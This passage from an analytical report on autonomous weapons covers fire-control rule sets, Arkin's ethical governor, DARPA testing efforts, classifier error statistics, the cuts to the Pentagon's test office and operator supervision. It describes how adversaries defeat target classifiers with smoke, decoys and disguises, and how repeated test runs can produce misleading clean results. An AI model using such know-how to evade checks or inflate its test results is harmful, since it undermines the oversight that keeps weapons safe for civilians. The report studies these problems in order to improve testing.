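$$\min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_8) = 1.$$

If any condition is false, the gun holds fire. If none is false but at least one is unknown, it also holds fire and prompts the operator for help.

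In the first case, an empty drone boat enters the zone at 01:00, doing 35 knots. All eight conditions are true, and the gun destroys it.

In the second case, spray covers the camera as a similar boat approaches. The deck is not visible in the image, so the identification condition is unknown. The gun holds fire and refers the decision to the operator, who has just over a minute before the boat is too close. If the operator cannot see the deck either, the boat gets through, and sailors may die if it is an attacker. An enemy who learns about this rule might lay smoke ahead of its drones.

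The condition requires a clear view of an empty deck, so the software treats a blocked camera as missing information. If the officers had written "the camera detects nobody on board", a camera covered in spray would have satisfied the condition.

In the third case, a late ferry has broken down and drifted into the closed zone with 40 passengers. A drone boat passes 80 metres from it. The ferry is well outside the 50-metre margin around the line of fire and the other conditions are also met, so the gun fires. The drone's explosives explode and kill people on the ferry. If the gun had waited ten seconds, the drone would have been nearly 200 metres from the ferry and still far enough from the warships for the gun to fire on it.

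Nothing malfunctioned, and the sensors correctly showed that every condition was met. The officers had considered where the gun's rounds would go but not where the drone's explosives would go. They could add a condition that no other vessel is within 200 metres of the target, but the enemy could then protect its drones by steering them close to ferries.

An enemy can also make a rule set approve the wrong target. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study for the missile maker Raytheon, describes a scenario in which an enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. If the defenders respond at once with a robot swarm, they commit a war crime. Brutzman and colleagues would have a person confirm what the ship is and authorise any lethal force. This helps only if that person has enough time and a source of information other than the faked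 signals.

### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for putting such rules inside a weapon is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed with US Army funding in the late 2000s. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and can block the attack or change the weapon and aim.

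The system needs four inputs: the proposed attack, sensor data, a set of constraints, and intelligence from the military network. The sensors label each possible target, for example as a combatant, with a degree of certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold that this certainty must reach.

Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. It has a logical form for the software to check, and a description in plain English so that the governor can tell an operator why it blocked an attack. Constraints from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term memory. The governor then makes its checks in a fixed order:

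1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The certainty about the target reaches the threshold.
3. The attack breaks no prohibition.
4. At least one obligation requires the attack.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected damage acceptable.

If an attack fails any check, the drone's governor blocks it. The fourth check is stricter than the law because it blocks the many attacks that the law permits but nobody is obliged to make.

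For the fifth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release point from which it would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. It estimates the casualties and damage for each point and keeps the point with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high, the governor tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon keeps the harm within the limit, it blocks the attack. A table sets how much harm to civilians and their property is acceptable for each of five levels of military need. The governor allows no such harm at the lowest level and even "high" damage at the highest. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical.

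The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. The drone's other software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an approved attack zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The military need was rated 2 out of 5, which allowed only low damage. The governor chose a bomb, which had a 90 percent chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20 percent for a missile. It rejected release points that would have damaged either building and selected one that spared both but could kill anyone in the taxi.

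These simulations show that the logic works when its inputs are correct. The team wrote that accurate target identification was a major assumption, and the simulation supplied the facts about the funeral and the hospital. The fate of the taxi's occupants also depended on an invented table, in which somebody had rated their deaths as "low" damage.

Operators could override the governor's constraints. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) considers the consequences of such overrides and presents a companion program that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. When asked whether the Department of Defense would use the design, Arkin said "you never really know".

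### Proving that software follows the rules

Later researchers have tried to replace demonstrations with proof. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes work that applied model checking to an autonomous aircraft.

A model checker explores every situation that a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings can reach, and looks for any that breaks a stated rule. The researchers verified that every plan the aircraft chose broke no ethical rules or, when that was impossible, as few as possible. Counting broken rules is a crude measure, since flying low over a school and crashing into it could each count as one.

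Before anyone can prove that a system obeys a rule, somebody has to translate the rule into logic. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) discusses attempts to do this for the Rules of the Air, which tell pilots how to avoid one another. This is difficult because some passages can be read in several ways, and a proof covers only the reading that the translator chose. Rules of engagement leave at least as much to judgement as aviation rules do.

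Other researchers enforce the rules while the system runs. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a separate program uses formally specified social, legal and ethical rules to steer a system away from forbidden behaviour. Users can change the rules easily, which would suit a war where the rules of engagement change weekly. But each change could introduce a mistake, so somebody would have to check the new rules as carefully as the old ones.

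*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends this idea to the whole chain of command. A legal officer would review the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan, all written as clauses that software can run. A "legal interlock" would check these clauses before the weapon acts. For some kinds of attack, several officers would each have an interlock, and every interlock would have to approve. The proposal is meant to apply the commander's judgement to every engagement at machine speed, but the commander would have made that judgement earlier. In the harbour, two officers' interlocks with the same eight conditions would both have approved the burst that killed the ferry passengers.

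### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants to measure how well a weapon follows such rules in difficult situations. Its ASIMOV programme develops tests for this but does not build weapons or their software. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme, so it should be near its end, but DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, reports no results.

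A DARPA-funded team that includes Kitware has reported some results, although its paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), does not name ASIMOV. The team broke five Pentagon principles for AI, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can record. It then sent a simulated drone to find and report military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of a scenario with different numbers of civilians at different distances.

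The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that had bystanders close by, even in the easier versions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be. The conditions they list for marking a target cover how sure the drone is of what it sees, but not what it should do when it recognises a civilian near the target, which may explain why it marked those targets.

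Under this scoring method, failing a test can raise a drone's score. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a drone's score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest test it passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest test and passes the others, so its score rises to 50. Its average is 40, whereas passing every test both times would have given it 30. A separate confidence figure falls to 83 percent to reflect the failure, but a commander who saw only the score would think this drone was better than one that had passed every test.

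*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues in another DARPA-funded group, uses Arkin's convoy example again and proposes a scale for scoring the use of force. An illegal use would score 0, minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it would score 1, and improvements would score higher. Letters would mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately accepting a disadvantage to reduce harm to civilians. The paper describes the method but gives no test results.

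Researchers have also begun to test whether language models know military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine, and warns that a good score does not show "readiness for autonomous use". The test leaves out enemy deception and uncertain sensor readings, both of which the harbour gun would face.

### Can anyone specify proportionality, surrender or hostile intent?

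The harbour conditions mostly concern things a sensor can measure, but several of the most important rules in war do not. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that programmers could not prepare a weapon for every situation in which it would have to judge proportionality, because that judgement depends so heavily on context.

Expected harm to civilians and expected military advantage have no common unit, so Arkin's table assigns levels to both. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive the weights automatically when scoring a weapon's decisions, and suggests that a weapon could use the method too. But calculating a weight with a formula does not make it morally right, and a commander who adopts that weight is still responsible for the trade-off.

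Some lawyers think a weapon does not need to solve this problem. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argues that people could set a cautious limit on civilian harm in advance for each kind of target. Work also leaves the decision to people, writing that the law "does not allow weapons to make legal determinations". On this view, the commander decides before switching the weapon on that any attack it could make within its limits would be lawful. Boulanin and colleagues also put the duty on the user, who must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects.

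That answer is persuasive for an empty harbour over six hours. It is less persuasive for larger areas and longer periods, because the commander has to foresee more situations. The military advantage can also change after launch. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while enemy tanks are approaching it, but very little once they have taken another route.

The law forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they want to surrender, but this is hard to write into rules because people can show it in many ways. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone by waving at it, and the people watching its video understood. Arkin's governor reclassifies someone who has surrendered as a non-combatant, but it relies on other software to detect the surrender. The harbour rules are relatively easy to write partly because an empty drone boat cannot surrender.

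Hostile intent is harder still, because it concerns what somebody is about to do. The sample rules for a military checkpoint in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) forbid lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. A sensor can show that a car is speeding up, but the driver may be a bomber or someone who has not understood the signal to stop. Another rule limits the system to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. This resembles the harbour gun's treatment of unknowns, but it protects the driver only if the software classifies the situation as ambiguous.

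People make these mistakes too. In 2005 American soldiers at a checkpoint in Baghdad fired on a car and killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who had just freed a hostage. According to an analysis of the war in Afghanistan cited by Work, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and people made most of those errors. This is a good reason to want better identification, but most of the errors that software might prevent are about what an object is. Better sensors would not necessarily reveal what a driver intends.

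### Should some targets be off limits?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Under its proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a missile or a warship, and only where no civilians are present. States would also limit how long, how widely and how often these weapons could attack, and people would have to supervise them. The harbour gun would come close to meeting these terms, although the broken-down ferry shows how hard it is to guarantee that no civilians are present.

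The ICRC argues on legal grounds that a target profile cannot track changes in a person's legal status. A soldier becomes protected on surrendering or being badly wounded, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Someone with a rifle might be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without a person having decided to kill them. The ban would resemble the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which victims also set off.

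One objection to the ban is that people and objects are hard to separate as targets. A weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews, who may also be trying to surrender. Supporters of the ban can answer that a tank remains a military object whatever its crew are doing, and that far more civilians could be mistaken for soldiers than for tanks. Another objection is that a small outpost may need an automatic gun against a mass infantry attack as much as a ship needs one against missiles.

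A third reply concerns precision. Work warns that if governments required people to supervise every step of every attack, commanders might choose less precise weapons and harm more civilians. That warning is about supervision, but opponents of a ban on targeting people make a similar argument. Their argument depends on evidence that software identifies enemy soldiers more reliably than people do in the same conditions. The Afghan figures do not provide that evidence, because they measure only how often people fail.

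### Why police rules are different

A soldier may attack an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away, because the law of war allows attacks on combatants based on their status. Police officers may not shoot anyone on that basis. United Nations principles from 1990 allow them to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. American constitutional law is less strict, but it still generally requires a reasonable belief that the suspect threatens death or serious injury.

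A target profile is the wrong starting point for a police robot, because the robot's rules would have to take into account whether a person is about to kill somebody and whether talking, waiting or a lesser weapon would work. Both depend on conduct that can change from one second to the next. Forbidding the robot to fire when either is unknown would rule out most shots. That is probably right for a machine, even though it could leave a hostage in danger.

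Self-defence, one of the usual justifications for police shootings, is also weaker when a robot fires. An officer may shoot a suspect who is about to kill them, but a suspect who aims at a robot threatens only property, so the shooting would be justified only if the robot were protecting a person.

San Francisco faced some of these questions in 2022, after a California law required police to get local approval for their military equipment. A city supervisor, Aaron Peskin, added a sentence to the draft policy that banned robots from using force against anyone. The police department replaced it with one that allowed deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors approved an amended version by 8 votes to 3. Under that version, only a few senior officers could authorise such force, and only after trying or ruling out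 alternatives. The department said it had no plans to give robots guns, but might use one carrying explosives against a violent suspect.

After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December. It banned deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

These robots were remotely controlled, so an officer would have made every decision to kill. The policy still shows how hard it is to define "last resort" in writing. In 2016, Dallas police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. Negotiations had failed, and the police said any other approach would have put more officers in grave danger. Critics ask whether a threat is still immediate if the police have time to fit a bomb to a robot and drive it to the suspect. San Francisco's policy let a senior officer judge that at the scene or by phone, but the rules for an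 autonomous robot would have to settle it in advance.

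## Testing target identification and estimating rare errors

The harbour gun's software can check a clock or a map almost perfectly, but one of its eight conditions requires it to identify a drone boat from radar and camera data. It does this with a classifier, a program that sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as "drone boat" and "fishing boat". Every classifier makes mistakes, so the navy needs to know how often this one misidentifies a harmless boat as a target, and how much testing is needed to show that the rate is low enough.

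### Why a 99 percent score can mean mostly wrong targets

Suppose the gun's sensors examine 10,000 boats in a year, and 20 of them are attack drones. The classifier recognises 95 percent of the drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other boats:

| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless boats | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

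The classifier's accuracy is 99 percent, meaning it classifies 99 percent of the boats correctly. But only 19 of the 119 boats it flags are drones, so its precision, the share of flagged boats that are real targets, is 16 percent. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 95 percent.

A program that never flagged anything would be 99.8 percent accurate, which is higher than this classifier's accuracy, but it would leave the warships undefended. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, gives the similar example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack and would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

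The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of all boats that are drones. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless boats that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

In the harbour $b$ is 0.002. Developers often test on images in which targets are much more common, because real examples are scarce and they want to use all of them. If half the test images showed drones, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 percent, but that figure would be nearly worthless for predicting how it would perform in the harbour. To reach a precision of 95 percent there, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless boats.

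The gun's other seven conditions would stop it firing at many of the 100 wrongly flagged boats. But these conditions offer less protection than they seem to, because they tend to fail on the same boats that the classifier misidentifies. A pilot launch hurrying out to a ship may meet them because it is small, fast and heading for a large vessel, and the classifier might mistake it for a drone for the same reasons. Asking an operator to confirm each target helps only if the operator does not simply accept the wrong identification.

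Developers can make the classifier more cautious by raising the score at which it flags a boat. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless boats flagged, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but also cuts recall from 95 to 80 percent. The gun would then flag 16 drones and about 10 harmless boats, and miss four drones instead of one. Testers plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold on an ROC curve to show the available trade-offs. The choice among them depends on how much harm each type of error would do, which the curve does not measure.

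Some popular scores obscure this choice. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 20 of the boats in a test are drones. A classifier that flags 40 boats, including all 20 drones, has an F1 score of 0.67, and so does one that flags only 10 boats, all of them drones. But the first endangers 20 harmless crews, while the second lets 10 drones through. The Department of Defense wants testers to check that both the training process and the final scores reflect how much users care about each error, and warns that a wrong metric can be worse than none.

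### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the navy wants to claim that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one harmless boat in 1,000. Testers send harmless boats past the gun one at a time and count the mistakes. If the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$.

The testers want a run so long that a classifier with an error rate of $p$ or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing it cleanly. They therefore set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms:

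$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For an error rate of one in 1,000, this gives about 3,000 trials. If one mistake occurs along the way, the testers need a longer run to support the same claim:

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake | Time for the clean run at ten trials a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 30 nights |
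| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 300 nights |
| Below 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | over 800 years |

This is what people mean by saying that a test supports a claim "at 95 percent confidence". The probability that the claim is true need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how good the classifier was likely to be before anyone tested it.

By this formula, the 500 clean trials of the rescue-code interlock would support a failure rate below about one in 170. That is ample for an interlock that is allowed to fail one time in 50, but it holds only for aircraft with working transponders. Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone in 215 versions of a scenario. Even if it had passed them all, and they had been a fair sample of real missions, the result would have supported no stronger claim than an error rate below about one in 70.

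A team can also get an error-free test run by repeating the test enough times. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is one in 1,000, giving it a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. After each failed run, the developers make a small change that they believe fixes the problem but has no effect. They have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one error-free run within ten attempts. An assessor should therefore ask how many runs came before the successful one.

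Pictures of the same boat are not independent trials. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will photograph a passing boat hundreds of times, but if the boat's paintwork makes the classifier misidentify it in one picture, the same will probably happen in the next. Three thousand pictures of six boats are closer to six trials than to 3,000. Trials with fishing boats also provide very little evidence about how well the classifier identifies helicopters.

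Engineers sometimes try to avoid the 3 million trials by testing radar and camera separately, which works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor wrongly flags one harmless boat in 1,000, independence would mean that both flag the same harmless boat once in a million, so about 3,000 trials of each sensor would be enough. Multiplying the error rates can fail here, as it does for interlocks with a shared power supply, because a rigid inflatable boat that looks like a drone on radar may look like one on camera too. Showing directly that the two sensors almost never err together would take about as many trials as the original claim.

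### When the trials do not resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless boat in 10,000 on clear nights and one in 50 in fog, and that a tenth of the boats pass in fog. Its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0021,$$

or about one in 480. A team that tested it only on clear nights would have a 74 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake, and would then claim an error rate less than half the real one.

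A change of viewpoint can reduce a system's accuracy more than fog does. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile, taken by one sensor at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. A weapon designed to refer uncertain identifications to its operator would not have referred these.

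New terrain, seasons and types of boat can all reduce a classifier's performance, as can ordinary changes in how people use a harbour, such as fishermen switching to faster boats. The Department of Defense calls this loss drift, and suggests detecting it by comparing recent sensor data with the training data. That requires fitting the weapon with equipment to record its classifier's inputs. The equipment takes up space, costs money and does not help with any single mission.

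An adapting enemy also breaks the assumption, because it will look for the conditions in which a classifier does worst. Once the enemy finds a decoy that works, the error rate against that decoy may be close to 100 percent, and the average error rate over thousands of earlier trials does not predict this.

In the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, with marines walking around it. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. Recording more marines walking might not have revealed that a cardboard box would defeat the detector.

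Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, serves a different purpose from the clean-run calculation because the team looks for the worst case instead of sampling ordinary ones. Any weakness the team finds is definite, but developers cannot derive an error rate from a failure to find one, since a more inventive team might have succeeded. In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced the results of an exercise in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested language models for military medicine and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise shows that a large group of users can find many problems quickly, but it did not involve targeting, and the total does not show how often the models would fail in a clinic.

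Testers can make trials more representative by dividing the conditions into categories and testing each combination. With four kinds of weather, three sea states and five classes of harmless boat, there are 60 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each would come to 180,000. Statistical methods called design of experiments let testers choose a small set of combinations and estimate performance in the rest. These methods work well if performance changes smoothly, so that testers can estimate performance in moderate rain from results in light and heavy rain. The performance of learned models does not always change smoothly. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, and that extreme errors are common far from the training data. Developers can train a model to do better in its worst cases, but this usually lowers its average performance.

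### What each stage of testing can show

A classifier normally goes through several stages of testing, in which the trials become more realistic and much fewer.

The cheapest trials use recorded images. Developers divide their images into one set for training the model, one for adjusting it and one for testing it. A laboratory can run a million images in an afternoon, so this is the only stage where the numbers in the table above seem easy to reach. But if the same boat on the same night appears in both the training and test sets, the model can score well because it has memorised that boat. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that testers take part in dividing the data. Testers should also check for wrong labels and unbalanced collections. A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may start to detect giraffes in pictures that contain none. The harbour gun's developers could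 cause the same fault with drones, because they have good reason to collect pictures of them.

Developers who have too few real images can generate artificial ones, but a model may then learn to rely on some detail that the artificial images share and real ones lack, such as unnaturally regular waves. Testers can compare the statistical patterns in the two sets, but nobody knows beforehand which patterns the model will rely on.

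In a simulation, testers can add what images leave out, including the boat's movement, the enemy's tactics and the gun's response. They can send 50 drones at once, or put a ferry full of passengers behind the target. The Department of Defense quotes advice from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, that testers should simulate thousands of cases, measure performance statistically, and then run live tests to check whether the simulation matches reality in the extreme cases.

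A simulation can misrepresent the world, so the team has to validate it. For the harbour gun, the team would first run the gun's actual software on the same type of processor the gun uses, because a simplified copy might not reproduce its faults. They would then recreate past live trials in the simulator and compare the results, including the radar returns, the look of spray on the lens and the timing of each signal. Predicting the outcome of a live trial beforehand is a stronger check. If the simulator predicts that heavy spray will cause two misidentifications in 100 trials and a live test produces seven, its model of spray is probably wrong. Teams can also check a fast simulation against a slower, more detailed one.

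Comparing the simulator with live trials works for common errors but not for rare ones. Suppose the simulator gives an error rate of one in a million, and 200 live trials produce no errors. Even if the true rate were one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse, there would be about a 90 percent chance of seeing no errors in 200 trials. The team can validate the parts of the simulation, such as the spray, but has to assume that the simulator combines them correctly. Testers most need simulation in conditions where no live data exist and the system may behave very irregularly, but the guidebook acknowledges that the available methods cannot validate a simulation in those conditions.

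On a test range, the gun uses its real sensors against real boats in real weather. Range trials often reveal problems the simulator's developers did not anticipate, such as glare from wet decks or vibration that blurs the camera. The trials are slow and expensive, and safety rules limit their realism. Testers will not put a ferry with 40 passengers beside a live target to see whether the gun holds fire, so they have to use an empty hull or disable the gun's ability to fire.

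Operational tests come last. Ordinary sailors run the gun using current tactics, while other people play a realistic enemy. These tests can show that the crew misread the display, or that they turn off the automatic mode because it raises too many alarms. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also values surveys of the crew's workload, fatigue and frustration, which no sensor records. But an operational test may consist of only a few dozen runs, and 30 runs without an error are only enough to support a claim that the error rate is below about one in 10. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live testing in every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", and calls for rigorous statistical comparison of simulations with physical tests.

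A claim that a classifier makes very few errors must therefore rest mainly on recorded images and simulation, with live trials to check how reliable they are. This evidence can be reasonable for a gun that covers two square kilometres of one harbour, because testers can record the traffic there for a year. It is much weaker for a drone that may fight anywhere.

### What the Pentagon asks of testers

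Directive 3000.09 applies its testing rules to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not the central test office oversees it. It requires realistic testing during development and in operational conditions, with analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Repeated cyber tests must show that the weapon can survive attacks on its software. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that its makers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. This requirement is sensible because an enemy may soon find a decoy that works. Later software changes require more tests.

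The directive doesn't specify an error rate, number of trials or confidence level. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters formal development, officials check that its test plans meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This allows for differences between weapons, since a single number could hardly suit both a harbour gun and a long-range drone. But each program's managers must argue for their own number, and managers short of money will be tempted to choose a less demanding one. The directive also makes one official responsible for overseeing concrete, testable requirements for "all non-AI elements" of these weapons, and leaves guidance on testing the AI to a separate office.

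The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable, their workings are opaque and their developers keep changing them. Its main advice is to involve testers from the start, when they can still influence the data, the contract and the requirements. If a weapon's maker does not let the government test the AI model separately, the guidebook says testers should design trials of the whole system around the known weaknesses of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes.

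The guidebook acknowledges that the Department of Defense had not yet published procedures for validating learned models or their training data, and it leaves generative AI to a later edition. The department has also issued a manual on operational testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), and a companion to the guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers therefore have much more guidance than they did in 2023, but whether anyone independent checks that they follow it depends largely on DOT&E.

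### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had gone to soldiers or into production without adequate testing. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans for major programs, judges the results and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. For autonomous weapons under its oversight, it also has to judge whether tests were realistic enough, including in how they represented what the enemy might do.

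On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Sources differ on the office's earlier size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, but the positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. The GAO list shows 30 positions in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026.

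Hegseth argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon added that the change would show greater trust in the services. Some people outside Hegseth's circle partly agreed. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025). He thought the office added value but called it "burdensome". Retired General Kenneth Wilsbach, then the nominee for Air Force chief of staff, wanted it to advise the services without the power to dictate how they test (Mesch, *Wilsbach*, 2025).

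Safety can be a reason to test quickly, because soldiers without a working defence against drones may die while testers wait for better data. Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead DOT&E, told senators in 2025 that the office had to shift from its original focus on hardware to constantly changing software. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, she proposed testing in small steps throughout a system's life and making more use of credible simulation. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reports that she did not want automation to replace live tests. Her plan suits machine learning well, but it needs people who can judge whether a simulation is credible.

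Critics say the office has lost those people. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts removed perhaps 250 expert testers, including contractors, and that the office would "unquestionably fail". William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, said the services' own testers might lack the influence to get a fault fixed. He thought an outsider was needed because the people who build or manage a weapon may not admit that they tested it badly. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who thought Hegseth acted partly because the office planned to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield.

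GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The number of programs on the office's list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them, but the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programs, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract for managing the database had stopped. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. That is a forecast rather than a count of missed faults, and the staff have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to read.

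Their second worry, which matters more for drones, was that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some operational tests. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, published in August 2026, quotes GAO's finding that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The directive's testing rules still apply to any autonomous weapons among the efforts DOT&E did not oversee, but the services would mostly be judging their own work.

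Congress has asked for the analysis behind the cuts and told DOT&E to report on their effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that the report had not arrived by May. A Senate committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adapting enemies. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

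In the summer of 2026 the office also took its unclassified annual reports off its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a department identity card, and that an official attributed the change to the risk that enemies would use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports. POGO, a watchdog group, has put copies online. The official's concern is reasonable, since an enemy who reads that a gun's classifier fails in smoke can use smoke to defeat it. But the law already lets the office keep such details in a classified report, as long as it also gives Congress a version that can be released publicly. Without that version, outsiders cannot check whether a weapon's low error rate comes from 3,000 realistic trials or from 30 on clear nights.

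## The human supervisor as a safety measure

When spray covers the harbour gun's camera, the gun holds fire and alerts its operator. Other weapons rely even more on people, who approve each target or watch an automatic mode and stop it when it goes wrong. Like an interlock, an operator who can prevent a wrongful shot is a safety control that will sometimes fail, so a hazard team that relies on the operator needs a rough estimate of how often that will happen.

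### What an operator needs in order to stop a shot

Suppose the harbour gun has mistaken a pilot launch for a drone boat and is about to fire. The operator will prevent the shot only if all of the following are true:

1. The operator notices that something is wrong.
2. There is still time to act.
3. The operator knows something the gun doesn't, perhaps from a radio call or a look through binoculars.
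4. The operator may stop the gun without asking anyone, and does not expect punishment for stopping it by mistake.
5. The stop command works.

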